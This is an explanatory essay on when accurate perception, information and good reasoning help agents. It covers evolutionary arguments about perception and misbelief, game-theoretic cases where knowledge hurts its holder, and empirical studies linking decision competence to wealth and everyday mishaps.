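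An organism whose goals vary therefore benefits from perceiving the environment separately from the payoffs. With one fixed goal, selection can combine the two in advance, so the organism needs to perceive only the result. With several goals, it has to work out a different payoff for each, and it can't recover differences in the environment that its senses have discarded. Dalla Riva's result still doesn't imply that organisms perceive the whole truth, because an organism gains nothing from noticing a difference that none of its tasks depends on.

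Hoffman's group also has a counting argument. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* argues that nearly all possible payoff functions fail to preserve structures in the world, such as the order of quantities. For example, there are 720 ways to assign six different payoffs to six salt levels, and the payoffs consistently rise or fall as salt increases in only two of them. The paper defends counting all functions equally as the standard unbiased choice, and argues that anyone who prefers another weighting has to explain why natural selection would favour it.

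This resembles the dispute about the no-free-lunch theorems, and one can reply similarly. If payoffs bore no relation to salt levels, a frog would gain nothing from any simple way of sensing salt. Berke and colleagues assumed, as Hoffman does in his simulations, that similar quantities tend to have similar payoffs. They also excluded every payoff function that only rises or only falls, yet perception still came to follow the order of quantities. So a set of goals can favour accurate perception even if no single goal in the set would.

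None of this settles Hoffman's larger claim about space and time. A frog could see the six salt levels as six unrelated colours and know what each colour meant for eggs and for food. Its experience wouldn't resemble salt at all, but the frog would have the same information as one with exact vision and could do just as well. Our percepts need to carry information about the world for us to pursue our goals, but they don't have to resemble it.

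### When needs are few and stable

Berke and colleagues accept that Hoffman may be right about simple animals. A dung beetle, for instance, may have only one use for its ball of dung. An animal like that can save energy by ignoring most of its surroundings.

Perceiving only a crude sign of something can save an animal effort, but the sign is reliable only while the environment stays the same. Males of one Australian jewel beetle try to mate with discarded beer bottles, apparently because the glass is brown, shiny and dimpled like a female's back. Hoffman often uses this example to show that animals can get by without perceiving the truth. It also shows that a beetle that recognises mates by a few crude features will make mistakes when something new in its environment has the same features.

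Even one stable need can require an animal to perceive quantities if it has more than one way to act. Dalla Riva cites a 2015 argument by the psychologist Barton Anderson about animals that must keep their bodies in balance. Suppose an animal needs a medium amount of salt in its blood and can either drink water or eat something salty. If it senses only that something is wrong, it doesn't know which to do. It needs to sense whether it has too much salt or too little, although both are equally bad for it.

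The philosopher Manolo Martínez also offers counterexamples to Hoffman in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019). He argues that Hoffman's reasoning works only on an extremely limited picture of how agents get information about their world. A richer picture could, for example, let an animal combine information from several senses. If the best pool for a frog depends on the salt in both the water and the frog's blood, no fixed label of "good" or "bad" for the water will always be right.

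### Are any false beliefs useful in themselves?

Selection could also favour false beliefs in animals whose senses work well. In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett asked whether selection ever favours a false belief because holding it helps the animal. They set aside lucky mistakes, errors that come from limited brains, and cases in which cautious behaviour would explain the facts without any false belief.

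That last condition rules out many familiar examples. Suppose that predators cause 5% of rustles in the grass, and that an animal loses 1 point by running away and 100 by getting caught. It would lose 5 points on average by staying put, so it should run. If it believes each time that there is a predator, it will be wrong 19 times out of 20, but it doesn't need that belief, because running is also the best choice for an animal that knows the true probability.

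McKay and Dennett concluded that, of the candidates they examined, only positive illusions met all their conditions. These are mildly flattering beliefs, such as an inflated view of one's own abilities. (Whether such beliefs really benefit living people is a question for a later section.)

In *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011), Dominic Johnson and James Fowler presented a mathematical model of overconfidence. Two animals can each claim a prize. If only one claims it, it gets the prize without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one takes the prize. Each animal is unsure how strong its rival is, and claims the prize if it believes it is stronger. Johnson and Fowler found that when the prize is large enough compared with the harm from fighting, animals that overestimate their own strength do best.

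For example, suppose the prize is worth 10 points, fighting loses an animal 2 points, and the animal has a 40% chance of being stronger than its rival. Even if the rival is certain to fight, claiming the prize gains the animal 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 points on average. In the model, an animal can claim the prize only when it thinks it is probably stronger, so an overconfident animal gains those 2 points and an animal with accurate beliefs misses out on them.

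The overconfident animal's false belief compensates for a bad decision rule. An animal with accurate beliefs could do just as well by fighting whenever its chance of winning is above 20%, which is the 2 points lost by fighting divided by the 10-point prize. The accurate animal would do better if the stakes changed, because a fixed bias suits fixed stakes, just as vision tuned to payoffs suits a fixed need. With a 3-point prize and a 40% chance of winning, fighting would yield an average of 0.4 × 3 − 2 = −0.8 points, so the accurate animal would back down while the overconfident one would still fight.

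Overconfidence could still be useful in itself if it changed how the rival behaved. An animal that believes it will win may be more convincing than one that is bluffing, and a convinced rival may leave without a fight.

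## When does knowledge hurt because other people respond to it?

As the last section described, an animal's confidence can persuade a rival to leave without a fight. People also respond to what they think someone knows. When their response does more harm than the knowledge does good, an accurate belief leaves the person who holds it worse off, and sometimes everyone else too.

*Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) gives an example from Bassan and colleagues. A card is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 guesses the color aloud, and then player 2 guesses. If the guesses match, each player gets $2. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

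When neither player has seen the card, player 2 does best by guessing the opposite colour to player 1, and each averages $3. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and each get $2. Player 1 also gets only $2 if she alone sees the card and player 2 knows that she has, because he then copies her. Ignoring the card and guessing at random wouldn't get her back to $3, since he would still copy her.

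Good's theorem about free evidence holds because an agent deciding alone can ignore what it learns and do no worse than before. In a game, the agent's outcome also depends on the other players, who may act differently because the agent is informed. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* explains that competitors are part of the environment, and that investigating another part of it may change what they do.

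If player 1 looks at the card without player 2 suspecting, player 2 guesses the opposite colour and player 1 gets $6. Looking therefore gains player 1 $3 if it stays secret and loses her $1 if it doesn't.

### News that destroys insurance

A public announcement can harm everyone who hears it. Jack Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) showed how this happens when people want to insure each other.

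Suppose Ana's field yields 100 sacks of grain in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, while Ben's does the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the sacks they get, so an extra sack matters less the more they have. If they agree to split the harvest equally, each gets 50 sacks whatever the weather, for a utility of √50 ≈ 7.07.

Suppose a forecaster announces the year's weather before the farmers agree to share. Whoever will have the harvest then has no reason to share it. Before the announcement, each farmer therefore expects ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5. Since 5 is the square root of 25, each would give up as many as 25 of their 50 sacks to stop the announcement. Hirshleifer likewise concluded that a community of people who dislike risk would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

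Hirshleifer thought it more realistic to assume that people trade before the news comes out, in which case the news does no harm. News can also help people produce more. Suppose knowing the weather lets the farmer with the productive field double the harvest. The table shows each farmer's expected utility.

| Effect of knowing the weather | No announcement | Announcement before they agree | Announcement after they agree |
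|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest stays at 100 | 7.07 | 5.00 | 7.07 |
| Harvest doubles to 200 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 10.00 |

If the announcement comes first, it has to double the harvest just to make up for the lost insurance.

### Secrets that benefit only one person

Hirshleifer's main argument was about information that only one person has. In his example, each person will have 200 units of corn if one state of the world occurs and 80 if another does. People can trade claims that each pay out corn in only one state. A claim to one unit in the first state costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim to one unit in the second costs 0.5.

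Someone who secretly learns that the first state will occur can sell the 80 claims that will turn out worthless for 40 units of today's corn, then use that corn to buy 133 more claims that will pay. They end up with 333 units instead of 200, and the extra 133 come from the people who traded with them. But if everyone learns the news, nobody will buy the worthless claims, so everybody ends up with the 200 units they already had and the news benefits no one.

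Secret information may not even improve the informed person's own production. Suppose they can invest in a crop that yields 25 units in the first state or one that yields 24 in the second. They know the second crop will fail, but they invest in it because they can sell claims to it for 24 × 0.5 = 12, while claims to the first crop are worth only 25 × 0.3 = 7.5. If everyone had the information, they would all choose the first crop.

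People may therefore spend more on information than it is worth to society. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run, although knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner who expects to make $90 by betting on their own horse wouldn't pay for the race alone, but several owners who each expect to make that much might split the cost.

However, speculators don't always keep their knowledge secret. After buying claims whose price will rise when the news gets out, they profit by publishing it. Other people can then use the news to choose better crops.

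### Ignorance that makes someone trustworthy

Knowledge can also hurt people by making them harder to trust. Suppose an owner keeps silver in one of two sheds and is thinking of hiring a guard, who can do the job honestly or break into one shed.

| What happens | Owner | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| The owner hires nobody | 2 | 2 |
| The guard is honest | 4 | 4 |
| The guard breaks into the shed with the silver | 0 | 6 |
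| The guard breaks into the empty shed | 0 | 0 |

A guard who doesn't know where the silver is gets 4 points for honest work and would average only 3 by breaking in, so the owner can trust him. She hires him and also gets 4. A guard who knows where the silver is would get 6 by stealing it. If the owner realises this, she doesn't hire him and each gets 2, so the guard is better off not knowing.

The knowledge doesn't hurt the guard if he can commit not to use it, for example by signing a contract with a penalty of more than 2 points for theft. It also doesn't hurt him if he dislikes stealing enough and the owner knows this. So whether a fact hurts him depends partly on his goals and on what he can commit to.

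The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that ignorance can also protect people from threats, since it is hard to coerce someone who can't receive the threat.

An outsider can exploit these effects. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) studies a "maven", who isn't playing but has information that matters to the players. The paper works out which outcomes the maven can bring about by choosing what to tell the players, and how much this power is worth. A maven who knew where the silver was could offer to tell the guard secretly, which would be worth 2 points to the guard. The maven could also threaten to tell the guard in front of the owner, and the owner and guard would each give up as many as 2 points to prevent it.

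### When everyone learns the same shortcut

Drivers with better information about routes can make everyone's journey longer, including their own. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) names this effect after the mathematician Dietrich Braess's discovery that opening a new road can slow all the traffic. In the informational version, the road already exists, and traffic can slow when more drivers learn about it.

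In one of their examples, retold here with invented places and units, drivers can reach a city by motorway or through a village. Roads A and B lead to the village, and roads C and D lead from there to the city. The 3,250 commuters know only B, C and the motorway, and the 1,000 local drivers know only A, D and the motorway. Then all the commuters learn about road A.

| Road | Minutes with x thousand drivers | Drivers before | Minutes before | Drivers after | Minutes after |
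|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5x | 1,000 | 5 | 1,500 | 7.5 |
| B | 10x + 7.5 | 750 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |
| C | 40x/3 | 750 | 10 | 1,500 | 20 |
| D | 20 | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Motorway | 10x | 2,500 | 25 | 2,750 | 27.5 |

Before the commuters know about road A, every journey takes 25 minutes. A single commuter who discovered it could take A and C and arrive in 15. But when all the commuters know about it, 1,500 of them go that way. Road A becomes slower for the local drivers, who switch to the motorway and slow that down too. Every journey now takes 27.5 minutes, and nobody can save time by changing route.

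Acemoglu and colleagues proved exactly which road networks prevent this effect. These networks consist of one or more sections in a row, and within each section, every route includes at least one road that no other route uses. The village network doesn't meet this condition because each of the roads A, B, C and D belongs to two routes. Few real networks meet it, so the effect is hard to rule out. In a network that doesn't meet it, some combination of travel times would produce the effect, but a particular city may not have those travel times.

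### Learners who respond less precisely

*Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2026) models players who adjust their behaviour over many rounds. In the model, players who respond less precisely to their results sometimes earn more than their opponents.

The University of Amsterdam illustrates one of the games with a shared office kitchen. In one version that Couto and colleagues studied, two coworkers get 1 point each if both clean. If only one cleans, the cleaner gets 0.1 and the other gets 1.5. If neither cleans, both get 0. Each does best when only the other cleans, but would rather clean alone than leave the kitchen dirty.

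In each round, one randomly chosen player considers switching between cleaning and not cleaning. They switch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β × gain)), where the gain is how much better the other option would be, and β is how sensitive the player is to the difference. A player who is cleaning alone would lose 0.1 by stopping, so when chosen, they stop 17% of the time if β = 16 and 45% of the time if β = 2. When the less sensitive player stops, the more sensitive one usually takes over, and so ends up doing more of the cleaning.

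We can calculate each player's long-run average from these rules.

| Player's own β | Against an opponent with β = 2 | Against an opponent with β = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

When the two differ, the less sensitive player gets 0.74 and the more sensitive one gets 0.63. But this compares two different players, as we did with A and B in the first section. To see whether precision helps a given player, we have to compare numbers within a column. A player who becomes less precise gains only about 0.01 against a precise opponent and loses about 0.01 against an imprecise one.

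Couto and colleagues then let sensitivity evolve by giving more successful players more offspring. In the kitchen game, sensitivity settled at about 5.6. In most prisoner's dilemmas, where each player does better by not cooperating whatever the other does, it kept rising. In their example, average payoffs fell as players became better at pursuing their own advantage. In some games where players gain most by cooperating with each other, the population split into very sensitive and very insensitive learners. Couto and colleagues didn't penalise precise learning in any of these games, so the effort of thinking can't explain the results.

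The model varies how strongly players respond to payoffs, not how much they know about the world or each other. Someone who understood how a colleague with β = 16 learns could choose never to clean. The colleague would then clean 83% of the time, and the person who never cleaned would average 1.25 points, compared with 0.74 for the imprecise learner. The result is therefore not evidence that understanding less is better.

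### Does secrecy remove the harm?

One reply is that knowledge itself is harmless in these cases, and people lose only because others know they have it. The table supports this for three of the examples. The informed person's result comes first in each pair.

| Example | Neither person knows | One knows secretly | One knows, and the other is aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game (dollars) | 3 and 3 | 6 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
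| Owner and guard (points) | 4 and 4 | 6 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Two farmers (expected utility) | 7.07 and 7.07 | 8.54 and 3.54 | 5 and 5 |

If Ana secretly knows the weather in advance, she agrees to share only when her field won't yield grain. If Ben realises that she knows, he can tell that she will agree only when he has the grain, so he refuses and neither has any insurance.

Neyman (1991) developed this reply into a theorem in *The Positive Value of Information*. He argued that we should treat a player's being informed and being uninformed as two situations within one larger game, not as two separate games. He proved that if one player's information improves and nobody else's changes, that player can't be worse off at equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy.

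Suppose player 1 sees the card with probability q. Player 2 knows q, but not whether player 1 has seen the card this time. Player 1 names the true colour if she has seen the card and guesses at random if she hasn't, so she is wrong with probability (1 − q)/2. Guessing the opposite colour earns player 2 an average of 6 × (1 − q)/2 = 3(1 − q) dollars. If q is below 1/3, this is more than the $2 from copying her.

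| Chance that player 1 sees the card | Her average if she sees it | Her average if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | $6 | $3 |
| Above 1/3 | $2 | $2 |

For any given q, seeing the card never hurts her, as Neyman's theorem requires, but a reputation for being informed can hurt her. She averages 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 3 = $3.90 at q = 0.3, but gets $2 at q = 0.4. People who habitually find things out often get a reputation for it, so Neyman's theorem doesn't show that the habit benefits them.

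It can also be hard to convince others that one is ignorant. If player 1 could look at the card unseen, player 2 would expect her to do so, because she would gain $3 by looking if he trusted her not to. She would have to prove that she hadn't looked. If they played repeatedly, a long run of correct guesses would reveal that she had been looking.

The reply fails for the drivers, because they respond to traffic and would crowd road A even if each believed that they alone had discovered it. Secrecy also doesn't protect other people, since Ben loses half his expected utility when Ana keeps the forecast to herself.

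Some games have several equilibria, which makes the effect of information harder to measure. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) points out that changing the players' information can change how many equilibria a game has. Whether the change in information seems to help or hurt may then depend on which equilibria we compare.

### When is it safe to know more?

More information can't hurt a player in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does. A better-informed player can still use it, so the opponent's response can't push them below that result. For example, if matching guesses in the card game paid each player $3, the players would always divide $6 between them. Player 1 would average $3 whether or not she looked, even with player 2 watching.

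Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extend a theorem by Marcin Pęski, which is the counterpart for zero-sum games of Blackwell's theorem about people deciding alone. Roughly, a change in what both sides know is good for a player in every zero-sum game if and only if it makes the player's own information at least as good and the opponent's no better. The two sides together gain nothing, because whatever one wins by knowing more, the other loses.

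Information is also safer when people have the same goals. In *Positive value of information in games*, Bassan and colleagues studied games in which one outcome is best for everyone once the players have the information. They proved that this outcome is an equilibrium, and that no equilibrium with less information is better for anyone.

But the players may still fail to reach that equilibrium. Suppose two friends always meet at the same café, which is worth 1 point to each, and both learn that another café would be worth 2. They get nothing if they go to different ones. If only one switches, both do worse than if neither had heard of the other café. Unlike in the card game, each friend benefits if the other knows what they know, because they can then agree where to meet.

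## Do people who reason better get more of what they want?

We can't work out from the theorems and models in earlier sections how much good reasoning helps ordinary people. Adults who do well on tests of reasoning tend to have somewhat more money and fewer mishaps than adults who do badly. But most of the evidence is correlational, so something else may explain the difference, and money may not be what these people want.

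"Reasoning better" can also mean several things. People are consistent if their choices or beliefs fit together, accurate if their beliefs fit the world, and intelligent, in the sense used here, if they do well on tests of vocabulary, puzzles and the like. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), the psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig describe someone who thinks there is a 99% chance that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1% chance that it does. These probabilities are consistent, because they add up to 100%, but badly wrong. Someone who gives a 99.9% chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1% chance that it does not is inconsistent but far closer to the truth. South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki held a view like the first person's, and an estimated 330,000 people died because it failed to provide treatment in time.

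### Money as a stand-in for goals

To test whether reasoning well helps people whatever their goals, we would need to know their goals. Researchers seldom record these, and instead measure wealth, health or how many mishaps people have avoided. Wealth is a reasonable stand-in because money is useful for many goals. But a nurse who gives half her salary to her sister may be getting exactly what she wants and still score low on wealth.

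Looking only at the most successful people is misleading too. Suppose 1,000 people each put their savings of $1,000 into a lottery that pays one of them $500,000, and another 1,000 people keep their savings. The gamblers end up with $500 on average and the savers with $1,000, but the richest person is a gambler, so a study of only the very rich would make gambling look like the better choice.

### Consistent choices and household wealth

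Economists can test whether someone's choices are consistent while assuming very little about what the person values. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, did this with 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 problems, each person divided points between two accounts, at an exchange rate that varied from problem to problem. At the end, the computer picked one problem and one of its two accounts at random, and the person received €0.25 for each point in it.

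Suppose the accounts are red and blue. In one problem, Eva can have up to 100 red points or 50 blue ones, or any mixture at that rate, and she takes 20 red and 40 blue. In another, she can have up to 50 red or 100 blue, and she takes 40 red and 20 blue. She could have taken her second choice in the first problem and had 20 more red points, or her first choice in the second problem and had 20 more blue points. If Eva prefers more points to fewer, no fixed ranking of the options explains both choices. Her choices become consistent only if we shrink both budgets by 20%, so she gets a consistency score of 0.80.

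The average score in the Dutch sample was 0.88. People with high incomes scored about 0.03 higher than people with low incomes, and younger people scored about 0.05 higher than older ones.

A perfect score doesn't guarantee good choices. Someone who always puts everything into the red account gets a perfect score for consistency, even when that means choosing a 50% chance of 50 points over a 50% chance of 100 from the blue account. Choi and colleagues therefore calculated a stricter score that also penalises such choices, and the average fell to 0.73.

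The researchers then compared people's consistency with their household's wealth, excluding pensions. They used the score of whoever handled the household's finances, and controlled for income, education, occupation, age and family structure. In their main sample of 517 households, people who scored one standard deviation higher had 18% more wealth. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.) For a household with the median wealth of €93,000, that is about €17,000. Other versions of the analysis gave figures between 15% and 19%, the same range as in the paper published in 2014. The stricter score didn't help predict wealth once the researchers controlled for the ordinary score.

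If hidden differences between households explained this link, accounting for more of them should weaken it. Choi and colleagues accounted for income from earlier years, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and how likely people thought they were to reach 80. None of these changed the link much. But the researchers couldn't account for everything that matters. For example, rich parents may give their children both money and practice in handling it. Wealth could also improve consistency if people with investments get used to weighing one asset against another.

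Choi and colleagues also cite a rival explanation from Scholz and others (2006), who found that a model in which every household saves optimally given its past earnings could account for more than 80% of the variation in wealth in their data. Differences in how well people make decisions may therefore explain much less of that variation than differences in what they earned.

Intelligence is harder to rule out. Some members of the panel had taken a three-question test with tempting wrong answers. One question was how much a ball costs if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. (The answer is 5 cents, not 10.) Scores on this test correlated only weakly with consistency (0.19, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Controlling for these scores somewhat reduced the link between consistency and wealth but didn't remove it. But three questions are a crude measure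 of intelligence, and the researchers had to fill in the average score for people who hadn't taken the test. Scores from a full intelligence test might have explained more of the link.

The experiment measures consistency rather than accuracy, because everyone knew that each account had a 50% chance of paying. Home ownership may be one way that consistency leads to wealth. People who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency were about 5 percentage points more likely to own their home, and Dutch tax law strongly favours owners. Equally consistent people might gain less in a country where taxes favour owners less.

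### Decision-making competence and everyday mishaps

Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and Parker (2007) compared reasoning with a much wider range of outcomes. They gave 360 adults in Pittsburgh a six-part test of "decision-making competence". Some parts measure consistency, such as whether people make the same choice when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains. Others measure accuracy, such as whether people who feel 80% sure of their answers are right 80% of the time. In another part, which is close to an ordinary intelligence test, people apply a stated rule, for example by picking the video player with the highest average rating.

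The participants also reported which of 41 mishaps they had experienced, mostly over the previous ten years. For each person, the researchers left out mishaps that the person had not been in a position to have, such as missing a flight for someone who had never flown. The half with lower test scores had experienced 32% of their possible mishaps on average, compared with 25% for the half with higher scores.

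Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff looked at each mishap separately in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (2015). The odds ratio in the table is what the odds of a mishap are multiplied by when someone's score is one standard deviation higher. A ratio below 1 means people with higher scores had the mishap less often.

| Mishap | Lower-scoring half | Higher-scoring half | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, controlling for age and social status |
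|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrown out of a rented home before the lease ended | 23.6% | 3.4% | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Suspended from school | 24.4% | 7.9% | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Went bankrupt | 12.2% | 5.9% | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Paid rent or mortgage at least two weeks late | 31.6% | 19.4% | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Owed more than $5,000 on credit cards | 30.1% | 43.6% | 1.43 | 1.49 |

Social status explains nearly all of the link between scores and late rent, but hardly any of the link between scores and eviction. People who scored one standard deviation higher had on average 0.26 standard deviations fewer mishaps overall, or 0.15 fewer after controlling for age and social status. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues also controlled for cognitive ability and reported that people with better scores still had fewer mishaps.

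These controls may be too weak or too strong. The researchers inferred social status from the organisation through which they had recruited each person, so some of its effect probably remains in the 0.15. But bad decisions can also lower someone's social status, in which case controlling for status leaves part of the harm they do out of the estimate.

The list of mishaps also reflects the researchers' idea of a good life. Parker and colleagues note that a divorce may be the best way out of a bad marriage. Higher-scoring people were more likely to have been lost for more than ten minutes while driving, which matters little to someone who enjoys exploring.

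In another long-running study, 146 people took a youth version of the test at 19 and the adult version at 30. Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence*, found a correlation of 0.50 between the two scores, which fell to 0.33 when they controlled for two measures of cognitive ability. So the test measures something fairly lasting that those two measures don't capture. This wasn't true of every part of the test. The correlation was 0.55 for applying stated rules, but only 0.07 for judging risks consistently and about zero for having the right amount of confidence, so scores on those last two parts at 19 hardly predicted scores at 30.

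People with higher scores had also been less delinquent as teenagers. But their mothers reported the delinquency when the children were 14, five years before the first test, so the scores came after the behaviour. Family background may have affected both. For example, people whose fathers had a history of substance abuse tended to get lower scores on the adult test, with a correlation of −0.20 that fell to −0.05 after controlling for cognitive ability. With the same control, most of the adult test's other correlations with background and behaviour also became too weak to distinguish from chance. More of the youth test's correlations remained, including some with risky behaviour.

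Parker and colleagues also cite a study by Weller and others (2014) in which children took the test first. Those with higher scores had fewer emotional, behavioural and social difficulties two years later. This makes it less likely that the difficulties caused the low scores, although a third factor could have caused both.

*Decision-making ability, psychopathology, and brain connectivity* describes a measure called "decision acuity", which is higher in young people whose choices are less erratic. It was related to mental health even after accounting for IQ. Erratic choices might harm mental health, or poor mental health might make choices more erratic. *Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making* points to research suggesting that personality and motivation also matter for real-life results.

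### Does inconsistency do any harm?

Arkes and colleagues doubt that inconsistency does people much harm. The classic argument that it does is the "money pump". Suppose a man prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a little for each swap. A trader could keep swapping fruit with him until he had no money left. Arkes and colleagues searched the literature and found 107 articles on the subject, but none that demonstrated this happening to anybody.

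They also looked at preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another. Suppose a woman with $2 prefers ticket A to ticket B, but values A at $3 and B at $5. A trader sells her B for $5, leaving her $3 in debt. He then gives her A in exchange for B, which she accepts because she prefers A, and buys A back for $3. She has lost her $2 and has no ticket. Of the 1,036 articles they found, only four tested whether people lose money this way. In one of these experiments, reversals fell from 33% of choices to below 5% after nine rounds of such trading.

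Arkes and colleagues conclude that people quickly learn to avoid or greatly reduce the reversals. But people learned because the reversals were losing them money, so the experiments also suggest that inconsistency can be harmful when somebody exploits it. People don't always learn when no trader is exploiting them. Some market experiments found fewer reversals over time, but Loomes and others (2010) found no decline over six rounds with real money. Someone who chooses a pension once and sees the result 30 years later has even less chance to learn.

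The authors also asked roughly 1,000 researchers for examples of inconsistency making people poorer, sicker or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one worth a closer look. They acknowledge that this lack of evidence does not show that inconsistency is harmless, since many researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test.

In the Dutch wealth study, people who chose inconsistently had less money, but their inconsistency may not have caused the difference. Eva may have contradicted herself because she wasn't paying attention, and inattentive people also lose money in other ways, such as forgetting to cancel subscriptions. If so, making her choices consistent would do little for her savings unless it also made her more careful.

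Some apparent inconsistencies aren't mistakes. The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who declines the last apple in a basket but would have taken an apple if there had been two. His choices look inconsistent if we consider only which fruit he ends up with. But he wants to be polite as well as to eat, and his choices serve both goals. We can't tell whether someone's choices are inconsistent until we know what they care about.

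### Consistent beliefs may not be accurate

If two beliefs contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, so a person whose beliefs were all true would also be consistent. But a consistent person can still have false beliefs. In *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians* (2016), Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer surveyed 125 academics, almost all economists, about the PSA blood test for prostate cancer and found no link between consistency and accuracy.

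Suppose an economist thinks that 10% of men have the cancer, that the test detects 90% of cases, and that it gives a false alarm for 20% of healthy men. Of every 100 men, 9 would get a true alarm and 18 a false one, so a man who gets an alarm should have a 9 in 27, or 33%, chance of cancer. If the economist also says 33%, their beliefs are consistent, even if all their estimates are far from the medical evidence. Berg and colleagues measured both the consistency and the accuracy of economists' beliefs and found a correlation of zero, and the economist with the most consistent beliefs had the least accurate ones.

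A sample of 125 can easily miss a weak link, and economists may be more uniformly good at arithmetic than other people. Even so, the survey gives reason not to treat a consistency score as a measure of how well someone understands the world. A patient deciding whether to have the test needs to know how often it is wrong, and can be consistent without knowing this.

Inconsistent people sometimes earn more than consistent ones. Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment by Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2011) with more than 800 people and 72 problems. Those who violated standard rules of consistency earned more on average, even after the researchers controlled for attitudes to risk, household income and success in school. But the people who earned less may still have got what they wanted. For example, someone who consistently prefers $50 today to $60 next month will earn less than someone who keeps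 changing their mind.

### Are some false beliefs good for people?

Some false beliefs may be good for the people who hold them. In 1988 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that mentally healthy people tend to think too well of themselves, overestimate how much they control, and expect too much of the future. They thought these errors, the "positive illusions" that McKay and Dennett discussed, help people to be happy, care about others and work productively.

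Researchers who test this idea have to measure happiness carefully, because people who describe their abilities too favourably may also describe their lives too favourably. Overrating one's abilities would then be correlated with reported happiness even if it did not make people happier.

An illusion may also help someone carry out an action while misleading them about whether to attempt it. Suppose a climber has a 60% chance of making a jump if she judges her chances correctly, and a 70% chance if she wrongly believes they are 90%, because confidence steadies her. Landing is worth 1 point to her and falling loses 3. If a rockfall forces her to jump, the illusion raises her average result from −0.6 to −0.2. If she could instead walk home for 0 points, she would do so if she judged her chances correctly. Under the illusion, she expects 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points from jumping, so she jumps and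 averages −0.2.

Psychologists have often cited depression as evidence that accuracy and happiness conflict. In a 1979 study, people pressed a button and judged how much control they had over a light. They had no control, for example, if the light came on 75% of the time whether or not they pressed. Depressed participants judged their control more accurately than the others. This finding, known as depressive realism, became a standard topic in introductory psychology courses, and Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* reports that scholars have cited the paper more than 2,000 times.

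*Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 1979 experiment with two new samples and found no sign that depressed people are more realistic. In one sample, people with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control. In the other, symptoms didn't predict any particular bias. InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic* notes some disagreement about whether this was a direct replication.

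Even if the original finding had held up, it wouldn't have shown that accurate beliefs make people depressed. Depression might make people less inclined to flatter themselves, while making them unhappy for other reasons. Don Moore, who co-wrote the 2022 study, says that knowing what we do and don't control helps us make good choices about things like our careers and health, according to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*.

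### Is it worth training to reason better?

Members of LessWrong have argued for years about whether studying reasoning improves people's lives. The site's *Value of Rationality* collects many of their posts. In "Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great" (2009), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that advanced training adds little to the ordinary competence that sensible people already have. Another member replied the same day with "Extreme Rationality: It Could Be Great", and Jacob Falkovich returned to the question ten years later in "Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?"

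The Pittsburgh figures partly support Alexander. Only 3.4% of the higher-scoring half had been thrown out of a rented home, so further training could help very few of them avoid it. Among those who had invested in shares, 49% of the higher-scoring half had lost more than $1,000, compared with 46% of the lower-scoring half, so better reasoning didn't seem to prevent such losses. But a list of mishaps leaves out the gains from good decisions. A defender of training could argue that its main benefits come from a few large choices, such as changing career or refusing a risky operation, which a study of late rent and lost keys would miss.

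The Dutch figures allow a rough estimate of what training might be worth in money. Suppose a 200-hour course raised someone's consistency by a quarter of a standard deviation, and the link between consistency and wealth were entirely causal. A household with €93,000 would gain about 4.5%, or €4,200, which is €21 for each hour of study. If only a fifth of the link were causal, the gain would be about €4 an hour. Most people could earn more than that by working, so the course would be worthwhile for them only if they enjoyed it or used what they learned for goals other than money.

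Teaching can at least improve test scores. Parker and colleagues (2015) report that Jacobson and others raised high-school students' decision-making competence by teaching them about decisions. But students may learn to recognise the kinds of question on a test without making better decisions outside it.

To test training in reasoning convincingly, researchers have to assign people to it at random, so that those who receive it are otherwise similar on average to those who don't. The two groups then differ mainly in their reasoning, like persons A and C in the first section. Researchers also have to ask people about their goals before the training starts and find out later how far they got. Training may change what people want, so missing a promotion isn't a failure for someone who no longer wants one.

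## Do better-informed societies do better by their own values?

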